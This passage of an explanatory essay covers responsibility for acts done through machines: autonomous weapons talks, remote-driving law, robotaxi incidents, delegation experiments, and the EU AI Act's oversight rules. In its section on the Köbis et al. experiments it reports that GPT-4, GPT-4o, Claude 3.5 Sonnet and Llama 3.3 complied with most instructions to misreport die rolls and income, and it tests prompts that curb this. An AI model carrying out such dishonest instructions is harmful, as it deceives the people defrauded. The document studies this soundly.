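Hiding the confidence score looks like the most useful of these measures, because an analyst who has already seen "97%" can hardly form an independent view. A written reason would at least leave some evidence that a person had thought about the target, though people in a hurry could paste the same sentence every time. All of these measures take time, and advocates of military AI argue that commanders don't have it. The delay is easiest to justify for targets that will still be there in an hour, such as a house, and there is no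 time for it when a missile is ten seconds from the ship.

### Judgement and control in the UN talks

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Most of the discussion takes place in a group of government experts that decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Just Security blames the slow progress partly on disagreement over how to define the weapons. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

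Governments also disagree about what people should have to do. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares some of their wordings. Britain's military rules refer to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 countries, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement.

The experts' draft has used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It looks like a compromise, since the United States uses "judgement", the 42 countries prefer "control", and "context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary. The experts' practical measures are less contentious. Their 2023 report already listed limits on the types of targets and on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates, as well as operator training. Most of these resemble requirements in Directive 3000.09.

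On 4 September, the experts finished their last session before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Four days later, Wondrasek pointed out that more than a decade of talks had produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The compromise wording would be stricter than the American standard if judgement and control are separate requirements. A commander can exercise judgement just once, before take-off. Control might also mean only setting the zone and the deadline beforehand, in which case the commander of the bomber-hunting aircraft has control for the whole mission. But if control means being able to call the aircraft back, the commander loses it as soon as the enemy jams the radio.

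## Traffic rules for remote drivers and remote advisers

Traffic law long assumed that the driver sat at the wheel. Legislators have now had to decide who is driving when the driver's seat is empty, and what that person still controls when the video arrives late. The radio link to a remotely driven car can also fail, even when nobody is jamming it.

### Steering and advising

Much of the discussion relies on J3016, a set of definitions from SAE International, an engineering standards body. J3016 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person in a control room steers, brakes and accelerates the car. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice to the car's automated driving system, which works out the car's movements itself.

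The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, repeats two of SAE's examples of assistance in *Remote Driving* (2023), its advice to the British government. In one, a car stops in front of an object it can't identify, and the assistant recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In the other, the assistant finds a way around unexpected roadworks.

Remote driving is a clear case of remote operation. Remote assistance reverses the usual arrangement, because the system requests information and a person provides it. The purchasing agent would have been in a similar position if it had asked the manager whether the notice about delays was genuine and then decided on 180 units by itself.

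The Law Commission treats people outside the car as drivers if they do any part of the driving, and holds them responsible for all of it. Steering, braking and accelerating each count, as does watching the road in order to intervene immediately for safety, even if the person watching never touches a control.

Several people the Commission consulted said that advice is hard to tell apart from control. Suppose an assistant tells a car to stop because something is wrong. If the car then changes lane and finds a place at the roadside by itself, the assistant hasn't driven it. If the car merely brakes where it is, the Commission thinks the instruction is indistinguishable from pressing the brake pedal. So the same command can be advice or driving, depending on whether it leaves the car anything to work out.

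### Germany's remote drivers and technical supervisors

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025 under a dedicated regulation, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025). The remote driver is legally the driver whenever they are steering the car or should be, so someone who looks away from the screen is still the driver. Remote drivers must be in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h.

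The company that runs the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable for accidents even without fault, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a law firm's guide to the regulation. The remote driver is liable like any other driver, and under German law drivers avoid liability by showing they weren't at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the remote driver.

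A separate German law covers vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. It took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the draft remote-driving regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024). These vehicles have no driver, but each needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres.

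Suppose a van is blocking the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The car proposes this to the supervisor, who must assess it and may approve it. Even then, the car must not carry out the manoeuvre if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor isn't the driver, so the rule requiring drivers to show they weren't at fault doesn't apply to them. Yet of everything that happens on the journey, crossing the line may be most clearly a person's own act, the supervisor's, much as signing a bill is the president's.

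### What 3.5 metres does to a choice

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. German law calls this distance *Fahrtverzug*, which the Bundesministerium für Verkehr defines as the distance a car travels without the remote driver's control because of the delay in sending data.

The regulation adds up two delays, the time a picture takes to reach the driver's screen and the time a command takes to reach the car. Together they may normally take 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. If the delay rises above that, the driver has to slow down until the uncontrolled distance is what it was before:

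new speed = old speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a driver doing 50 km/h must slow to 40. If the delay hasn't improved by then, the system repeats the calculation from 40 km/h and the driver must slow to 32, then to about 26. If the connection stays bad, the car eventually slows to near walking pace.

Suppose the picture takes 150 of the 250 milliseconds to reach the remote driver, and the command takes the other 100 to reach the car. A driver who steers right is reacting to the street as it looked when the car was 2.1 metres further back, and the wheels turn after the car has travelled another 1.4 metres. This delay hardly shows that the driver didn't choose to steer right, since people inside cars act late too. Someone who needs a second to react to a hazard travels nearly 14 metres in that time, and a quarter-second network delay adds 3.5 metres.

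A driver can also learn to allow for a steady delay, as a helmsman allows for a ship that turns slowly. The Law Commission mentions "jitter", a delay that keeps changing. This is worse because the driver cannot correct for it in advance. The German control station must display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance, so the driver at least knows how far ahead to plan.

So a short delay leaves the steering as the driver's act but limits how much of the result can be attributed to the driver. If a child runs out within those last 3.5 metres, the driver chose the street and the speed, but made no choice that took the child into account. A great deal can change before a signal reaches Matthias's Mars vehicle. In a quarter of a second, very little changes on an empty, straight road, but beside a school enough can change to affect the result.

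When the link fails altogether, the German regulation requires the car to detect the failure and stop in as safe a place as possible, with its hazard lights on. The engineers who wrote the fallback have decided much about that stop in advance, and the driver hasn't chosen it. The engineers may have decided badly. The Law Commission describes a basic system that brakes while the car keeps going in its current direction. Where the lane curves left, a British car with this system could cross the centre line and stop in front of oncoming traffic.

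### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with cars that drive themselves. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs someone to watch it doesn't qualify. The main scheme for authorising self-driving cars still wasn't in force in June 2026.

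Once it is, the person in a position to take over an authorised car will be its "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle, so nobody in a control room can be one. They will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while they are reading a newspaper, they will have committed no offence.

Users still count as the driver for other purposes, and the immunity doesn't cover their own condition, so being drunk remains an offence. But the UK Parliament specified that treating users as drivers "does not mean that any particular behaviour of the vehicle" counts as brought about by them when it wasn't. Few statutes separate a legal role from authorship so openly. German law assigns the role without adding this limit for some automated cars that still need a driver. Whoever switches on the automation and uses it to control the car is the driver,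 even without steering.

The British immunity can end during a journey. The car may issue a demand that the user take over, and must give them enough time to do so. If they don't, the immunity ends when that time runs out, with one exception. The car's authorisation requires it to deal safely with an unanswered demand, and if it crashes because it fails to do so, the user is still immune for the crash.

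Users commit another new offence if they engage the self-driving feature when it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the vehicle made it dangerous to use in that way. It makes sense to treat engaging the feature as the user's own act, because it may be the last thing they decide before the crash.

For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed company will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Running a car with neither a driver nor such a company is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

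### A fairer rule for remote drivers

Remote drivers do not have this immunity. When the Law Commission examined the law in 2023, nothing expressly required a driver to be inside the car, so a remote driver faced the ordinary driving offences. Some of these do not require fault, so a remote driver could be guilty of using a car with bald tyres even if they had never seen the tyres.

The Commission proposed a defence for people who drive for a licensed company. They would not be guilty if a competent and careful driver in their circumstances wouldn't have known of the problem, or wouldn't have avoided the offence. That driver is assumed to have the same workstation, however poor, and the same signal. In the Commission's example, the connection drops and the car drifts into the opposite lane. The connection returns, but another vehicle hits the car before the driver can steer it back. A court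 would have to decide what a competent and careful driver could have done in the moments after the connection returned.

The Commission wanted insurers to compensate injured people without proof of fault, whether someone was driving the car or only advising it at the time. Victims therefore wouldn't have to wait for anyone to draw the difficult line between driving and advising. The line would still matter to the person in the control room, because drivers face much more criminal liability than assistants do.

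| Role | Who is the driver? | Who pays for an injury? | What if the link, or the person, fails to respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German remote driver | The person steering from afar | The keeper, even without fault, and the driver unless blameless | The car slows when the delay grows and stops itself when the link breaks |
| German technical supervisor | Nobody | The keeper, even without fault, and the supervisor if at fault | The car stops itself |
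| British user-in-charge | The user, with immunity for how the car drives | The insurer, when the car was driving itself | The car must deal safely with an unanswered demand |
| British remote driver, as the Law Commission proposed | Anyone who steers, brakes or monitors in order to intervene | The insurer, without proof of fault | The company must show beforehand that the car can limit the risk |

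### What robotaxi companies told a senator

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora, a company with driverless lorries, replied that its specialists only give advice and can't steer, brake or accelerate (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also said their staff don't drive.

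Tesla was the exception, though its letter describes direct control as a last resort that staff can begin only at 2 mph or less and use only up to 10 mph. Electrek (2026) describes two crashes in which a remote driver had taken over because the car needed help. In July 2025 one driver steered the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars were in Austin and had no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

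Delay probably explains little of this, because a car at 8 mph covers less than a metre in 250 milliseconds. The operators seem more likely to have misjudged what they saw, and these crashes are as clearly a human driver's doing as any in a car park. Yet Tesla didn't list a remote driver in its federal crash reports until a later crash in Houston. Its other reports listed someone in the vehicle or left the field blank, so these reports are weak evidence of who was driving.

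Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo says in its letter that they answer requests from the cars rather than watch them, and that the car usually resolves the problem itself before the answer arrives. About half of the staff work in the Philippines, where the typical delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction. The round trip takes half a second, far longer than Germany allows for remote driving, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Waymo says its cars drive themselves and can reject advice that has become unsafe.

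That is a good answer for a suggested path, because the car can detect whether a cyclist has since moved into it, but a worse one when the car needs information it can't work out itself. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

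By SAE's definitions this was assistance, since the car chose its own speed and path. But the assistant's one-word answer settled the question that mattered. Like the drone crew in Uruzgan, the assistant made the mistake but did not carry out the act. Distance was not to blame, since the assistant was in Michigan.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to say how often their staff step in. That figure would be useful only if it were broken down by type of request, because Waymo's staff also check whether cars are clean, and many such checks involve less driving than one answer about a school bus.

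### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She was looking down until about a second before the impact. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

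The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

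Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

A plea bargain is poor authority on whose act a killing was, because no court had to decide. But the crime Vasquez admitted fits what she did. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, and she did that by not watching the road. She didn't steer the car at Herzberg or decide not to brake. An attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the death, so she could have taken control and didn't. She is to blame for that failure, but it doesn't make the software's driving her act.

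The Law Commission's proposed defence wouldn't help a remote driver who behaved in the same way, since a careful driver looks at the road. The German regulation also tries to prevent this situation. The control station must check continuously that the remote driver is present and attentive. It must warn a driver whose attention lapses, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop.

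## Experiments on people who act through machines

Psychologists and economists study how people behave when a machine acts for them. They give participants a small reason to be selfish or dishonest, then compare those who act for themselves with those who act through a program. The results show what people will ask a machine to do that they wouldn't do themselves, but they can't settle whose act it was.

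### Rolling a die through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

The first two studies used a common test of honesty. Participants saw a die roll on their screen, reported the number and earned one cent per point. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that people who cheat at this task are also more likely to do things like dodge fares.

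In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three instructed a simple program to report for them, each in a different way:

- **Rules.** Participants wrote down which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one was sometimes too high, and one was all sixes.
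- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, except that those in the last three groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the results below exclude them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest | 95% confidence interval, study 1 | 95% confidence interval, study 2 |
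| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

In study 1, the odds of cheating were about 13 times as high when participants gave the machine training data or a goal as when they gave it rules or reported in person. In study 2, the odds were about 20 times as high.

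The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted goal-setters as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. They counted each of the five middle positions as partial cheating. If the positions were evenly spaced, each notch was worth about four cents. People who set the dial at random would have landed on the honest position one time in seven, or about 14% of the time, which is almost the same as the 15% who did.

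But the goal-setters weren't choosing at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated chose full profit, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports, while chance would have put only a sixth there. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. So goal-setters did cheat much more, though the drop in honesty from 75% to 15% probably exaggerates the difference.

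### Why vaguer instructions went with more cheating

Most people like to think of themselves as honest, and Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much cheating damages that self-image. To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 3, report 6", which is hard to mistake for anything but a lie. A participant with a dial only has to turn it toward profit, and the program determines which false numbers to report.

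However, setting the dial to full profit, though a vague instruction, fixed every report as firmly as a rule to report six every time, because ten dice can add up to 60 only if they all show six. Participants had also seen an animation of how the programming worked. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were accurate. Most participants therefore probably knew roughly what their program would do.

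The goal-setters who chose full profit did something closer to scripting, although they look like configurers. The ten sixes, eight of them false, were as much their doing as if they had written the rule. The groups differed mainly in how openly people had to ask for a lie, and much less in how far they left the decision to a machine.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation less well. The researchers had expected more people to hand over the task when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so whatever the method. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and found no clear pattern. People may also take a dial with profit at one end as a sign that pursuing profit is normal. The researchers got similar results with other labels, but those still mentioned profit.

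People can also delegate without giving any instructions, by choosing who will act for them. In an additional experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar, earlier finding by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber with human agents. People who had to share money through somebody else tended to choose whoever would give away the least, and donations fell.

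A manager who tells the purchasing agent to forge a complaint to get a discount commits fraud, but one who writes "get the price down, whatever it takes" has a much better defence if the agent then forges one. The die-roll results suggest that some managers would choose the second wording to avoid writing the first. If so, a vague instruction is poor evidence of innocence when its writer could easily guess the result.

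### Telling people and language models to cheat

In study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a person and one for a chatbot, and also reported the rolls themselves. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%. There was no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

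People and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, differed in how often they carried out instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the writers' instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4 without revealing whether they were meant for a human or a machine. The people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. Both the people and the model almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

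Study 4 replaced the die-roll task with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. The researchers analysed the instructions of 695 people, after excluding 41 probable bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense, and had 869 others carry them out. Compliance with instructions to declare nothing was lower than in the die-roll task, at 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4, but the gap remained. Participants also asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. That difference is small compared with the one between setting a goal and writing rules.

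Many of the human agents refused to cheat, just as a House proxy could refuse to cast a disgraceful vote. When the agent is a compliant program, whether the cheating happens depends almost entirely on what the instructor wants. This strengthens the case for calling the cheating the instructor's own act.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse requests to cheat. Without an added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then added one of three messages. The mildest was a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the next was a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the strictest was an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end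 of the user's request.

The outright ban at the end of the user's request worked best. It was the only one of the six combinations that stopped the three models other than GPT-4 from cheating in most cases. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded well to all six.

A ban on misreporting dice does not prevent forged complaints, so a firm that relied on such bans would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate ban for it. Users who want to cheat won't add a ban themselves, but the firm could have its software add one automatically, as the researchers did.

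These figures come from tests in January 2025 of four models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may refuse more or less often. The findings on how people give instructions should go out of date more slowly, because the programs in the first two studies weren't advanced AI.

All of these experiments took place online, among Americans, with very little money at stake. Nobody risked a job or had to face the person they cheated. In both language-model studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. That preference was strongest among honest participants, so the people who use machines for tasks like these may include a disproportionate number of cheaters.

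### People who planned ahead cooperated more

Other experiments suggest nearly the opposite. *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) tested whether people are fairer when they program an agent to act for them. In the first experiment, 197 people each had 20 lottery tickets and offered some to another player. In one game, the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In another, rejecting the offer left only that player with nothing.

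People who programmed an agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for those who made the offer directly. The effect was small, with programming accounting for about 2% of the variation in offers after setting aside other differences between the groups.

In the second experiment, 198 people received an unfair offer of two or three tickets out of 20. Those who had programmed an agent accepted it 39% of the time, compared with 62% for those who answered directly. Rejecting the offer means giving up tickets to make a point about fairness, so de Melo and colleagues count the lower acceptance rate as greater concern for fairness.

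Their fourth experiment, in which 96 people tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer who made consistently bad offers, is harder to interpret. Only 23% of those who used an agent reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. Agent users also made higher final demands, averaging 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307. Both people who insist on fairness and people who are greedy would hold out against such a buyer, so the generous offers in the first experiment are better evidence that programming makes people kinder, even though that effect was smaller.

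In 2019, the same three researchers published five further experiments, on self-driving cars, in *PNAS*. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that they had 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. Each time their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half made the choice at each of ten stops, and half programmed their car beforehand. Those who programmed it were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

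Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game. It also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars. Gratch said the team had expected the reverse, because earlier work on human go-betweens suggested that acting through AI would make people more selfish.

People are less generous to a machine that represents somebody else. In the ticket experiment, participants offered 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent acting for a human. Both opponents were the same script, so only the participants' beliefs about their opponent differed. A manager who programs a purchasing agent might therefore treat suppliers a little better than before and get slightly worse treatment in return.

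### Whether rules and goals explain the difference

The agents in the first three ticket experiments did exactly what their owners specified. De Melo and colleagues gave them minimal autonomy and left freer agents for later work. Their participants were writing scripts, whereas the worst cheating in the die-roll studies came from people who set a goal. The results may differ because people who have to spell out what a machine will do must think about its actions, while people who set a goal can avoid thinking about them.

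That is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. The people who wrote rules in the die-roll studies were also less honest than those who reported in person (75% against 95%), which Köbis and colleagues hadn't anticipated. If writing explicit rules generally made people behave better, the rule-writers should have been at least as honest.

The third experiment by de Melo and colleagues offers a better clue. They divided 300 people into three groups, each of which faced unfair offers. One group programmed an agent, another stated in advance how they would respond to every possible offer, and the third responded on the spot. People who programmed an agent accepted 45% of the unfair offers, those who planned ahead without one accepted 46%, and those who responded on the spot accepted 60%.

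Deciding in advance changed people's behaviour, while acting through a machine made no detectable difference. The researchers think that people who consider every case at once look for a principle that covers all of them, and fairness is an obvious candidate. For the self-driving cars, they think planning made the immediate comfort of cool air less prominent.

Planning could do much less to improve behavior in the die-roll task, because people are unlikely to lie on impulse for an extra three cents. Almost everyone who reported in person was honest, so a change in method could hardly increase honesty but could easily reduce it. Someone reporting in person also has to tell each lie separately, as the rolls come up, whereas someone writing rules can set up all the lies before the first roll. The tasks also test different things, because a person can be generous with lottery tickets and still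 misreport a roll to a researcher.

The two sets of results are compatible. Deciding in advance seems to make people somewhat fairer to others, while handing the act to a machine seems to make lying easier, especially when the goal is vague. But the studies used different tasks, so this conclusion is not firm. A good test would use a single task and separately vary when people decide, how explicit they have to be, and whether a machine carries out the decision.

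Such a test would also have to distinguish between ways of training a machine. In the phone negotiation, participants trained their agent by deciding on 21 example offers, three for each of seven rounds. In the die-roll studies, participants picked a set of examples that other people had produced. Both are training by example, but only the negotiators had to make the decisions they wanted the machine to imitate.

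*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) adds some support for the more hopeful results. As its title indicates, people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

A machine's features can also influence the choices of people who operate it remotely. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), 300 people in 150 pairs remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game that required coordination. The drivers chose their moves in real time, but they gave way to each other more when the vehicles had automatic braking.

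### Who gets the blame

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied blame between people in a 2012 experiment called "Shifting the Blame". One participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or delegate the choice to someone else. Participants who lost out could then punish the others. When the delegate chose the unfair division, the punishment fell mostly on the delegate. Participants had a strong motive to delegate because it was an effective way to avoid blame.

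This agrees with Hart and Honoré's view that a free and informed choice by someone else makes the act theirs. It also shows why that view can be convenient for the person delegating, who may have guessed what the other would do. But we can't tell from the experiment what happens when the go-between is a program, which nobody can punish by taking its money.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while control was shared between a primary and a secondary driver, each of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

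The preprint dates from March 2018, the month of the Uber crash in Tempe. Both the software and the safety driver had failed, but prosecutors charged only the driver. This is only one case, and the prosecutors had legal reasons for their decision, but it is the kind of outcome that worried Awad and colleagues. They thought juries might react too weakly to faulty AI when a human had also made a mistake, and suggested that national safety rules might control such cars better than lawsuits.

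Judges may lean the other way. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an accident in the same circumstances.

These findings needn't conflict. The study of judges compares a machine with a human driver, whereas Awad and colleagues' most striking result concerns a machine and a human who fail together. People may be harsh on a machine that fails alone and still prefer to blame a human when one is available. The judges were also deciding liability, which would normally fall on a company or its insurer, and it's easier to make a company pay than to say a car has done wrong. If people do prefer to blame a human, a company could reduce the blame on its machine by seating someone beside it, even someone who could do very little.

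Philosophers who worry about a responsibility gap want to know who deserves the blame, and these experiments measure only who gets it.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. One way to measure it is to have people estimate the time between an action and its effect. When people deliberately press a button and a tone follows, they usually judge the gap to be shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. Researchers call this intentional binding and often treat a shorter estimate as a sign that the person feels more in control.

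Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method on 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of whom had any particular skill at flying. They watched a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading whenever another aircraft got in the way. The computer always detected the conflict, but how much of the rest it did varied:

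| Level of automation | Who chose the new heading? | Who entered it? | Who pressed the button to start the turn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After each turn, a message showed whether it had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After every nine turns, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

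The more the computer did, the longer the time estimates and the lower the ratings were. The level of automation accounted for 69% of the relevant variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings.

The middle of the table is the most interesting part for authorship. At three of the four levels, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button, yet people felt less like the cause when the computer had chosen the heading. A manager who clicks "approve" on an agent's proposed order for 180 units might well feel the same. That feeling has some basis, because the manager did decide less, but it doesn't determine whose order it was.

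The time estimates are tentative evidence. The sample was very small, at thirteen people, and automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Under full automation, participants had no keypress to judge from and timed the gap from a light and a sound instead, which is a somewhat different task.

Binding may not measure agency at all. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research in which the effect appeared whenever one event caused another, even when the experimenters controlled for agency and intention. Attention and predictability may also affect it. If so, the estimates could show that people saw a weaker connection between the button and the result, but not that they felt the turn was less their own.

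*Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and scores on a sense-of-agency questionnaire in about 80 people, roughly half of them patients. This counts less against Berberian and colleagues because they compared each person's answers across four levels of automation, while the depression study compared different people with one another. Binding might still track changes in one person's sense of agency even if it can't show which of two people has the stronger sense.

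The ratings avoid this problem because participants reported how much they felt they had caused. But people can misjudge how much they caused, and designers can influence that feeling. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they could choose among more options. A purchasing agent that offered the manager 120, 180 or 240 units might therefore make the manager feel more like the author than one that proposed only 180, even if the agent had picked all three numbers and left out the right one.

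The same article reports that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves, though giving the order was also their own act.

The feeling of control may matter more for safety. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions the theory that operators who no longer feel in control of automated equipment are worse at taking over when it fails. It cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an accident in which operators may have struggled to take over. A designer could try to restore the feeling, but Berberian and colleagues left to later research whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

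## Supervision of deployed AI agents: duties, usage data and incidents

People who feel less in control of a machine may also check it less. European law will soon make overseeing certain AI systems part of some people's jobs, and AI companies and researchers have published figures on how closely people watch the agents they already use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as sorting job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness, while Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can:

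1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
2. stay aware that they may rely on its output too much,
3. interpret its output correctly,
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
5. bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system becomes dangerous, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

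These duties don't apply yet. For the uses in Annex III, amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed that the amendments were in force by the end of July 2026. For the products in Annex I, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Buying parts isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the manager with the purchasing agent will have none of these duties. But Article 14 is a fairly detailed legal description of what a supervisor should be able to do, though it mostly doesn't require the supervisor to do it. One exception is that two people must generally confirm a match by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a supervisor could have all five abilities and never use them,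 and the supervisor's decisions would then have no effect on the system's outputs.

American law deals with supervision through negligence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that principals who don't take reasonable care to supervise their agents can be liable for that failure, and that how much care is required depends on the context. The principal is then at fault for the poor supervision, not for the harmful act itself.

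### Why a supervisor may not supervise

The second item in Article 14 refers to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This leads to two kinds of mistake. The manager might approve 180 units because the agent reports a shortage, although the storeroom is visibly full, or might miss a real shortage because the agent didn't report one.

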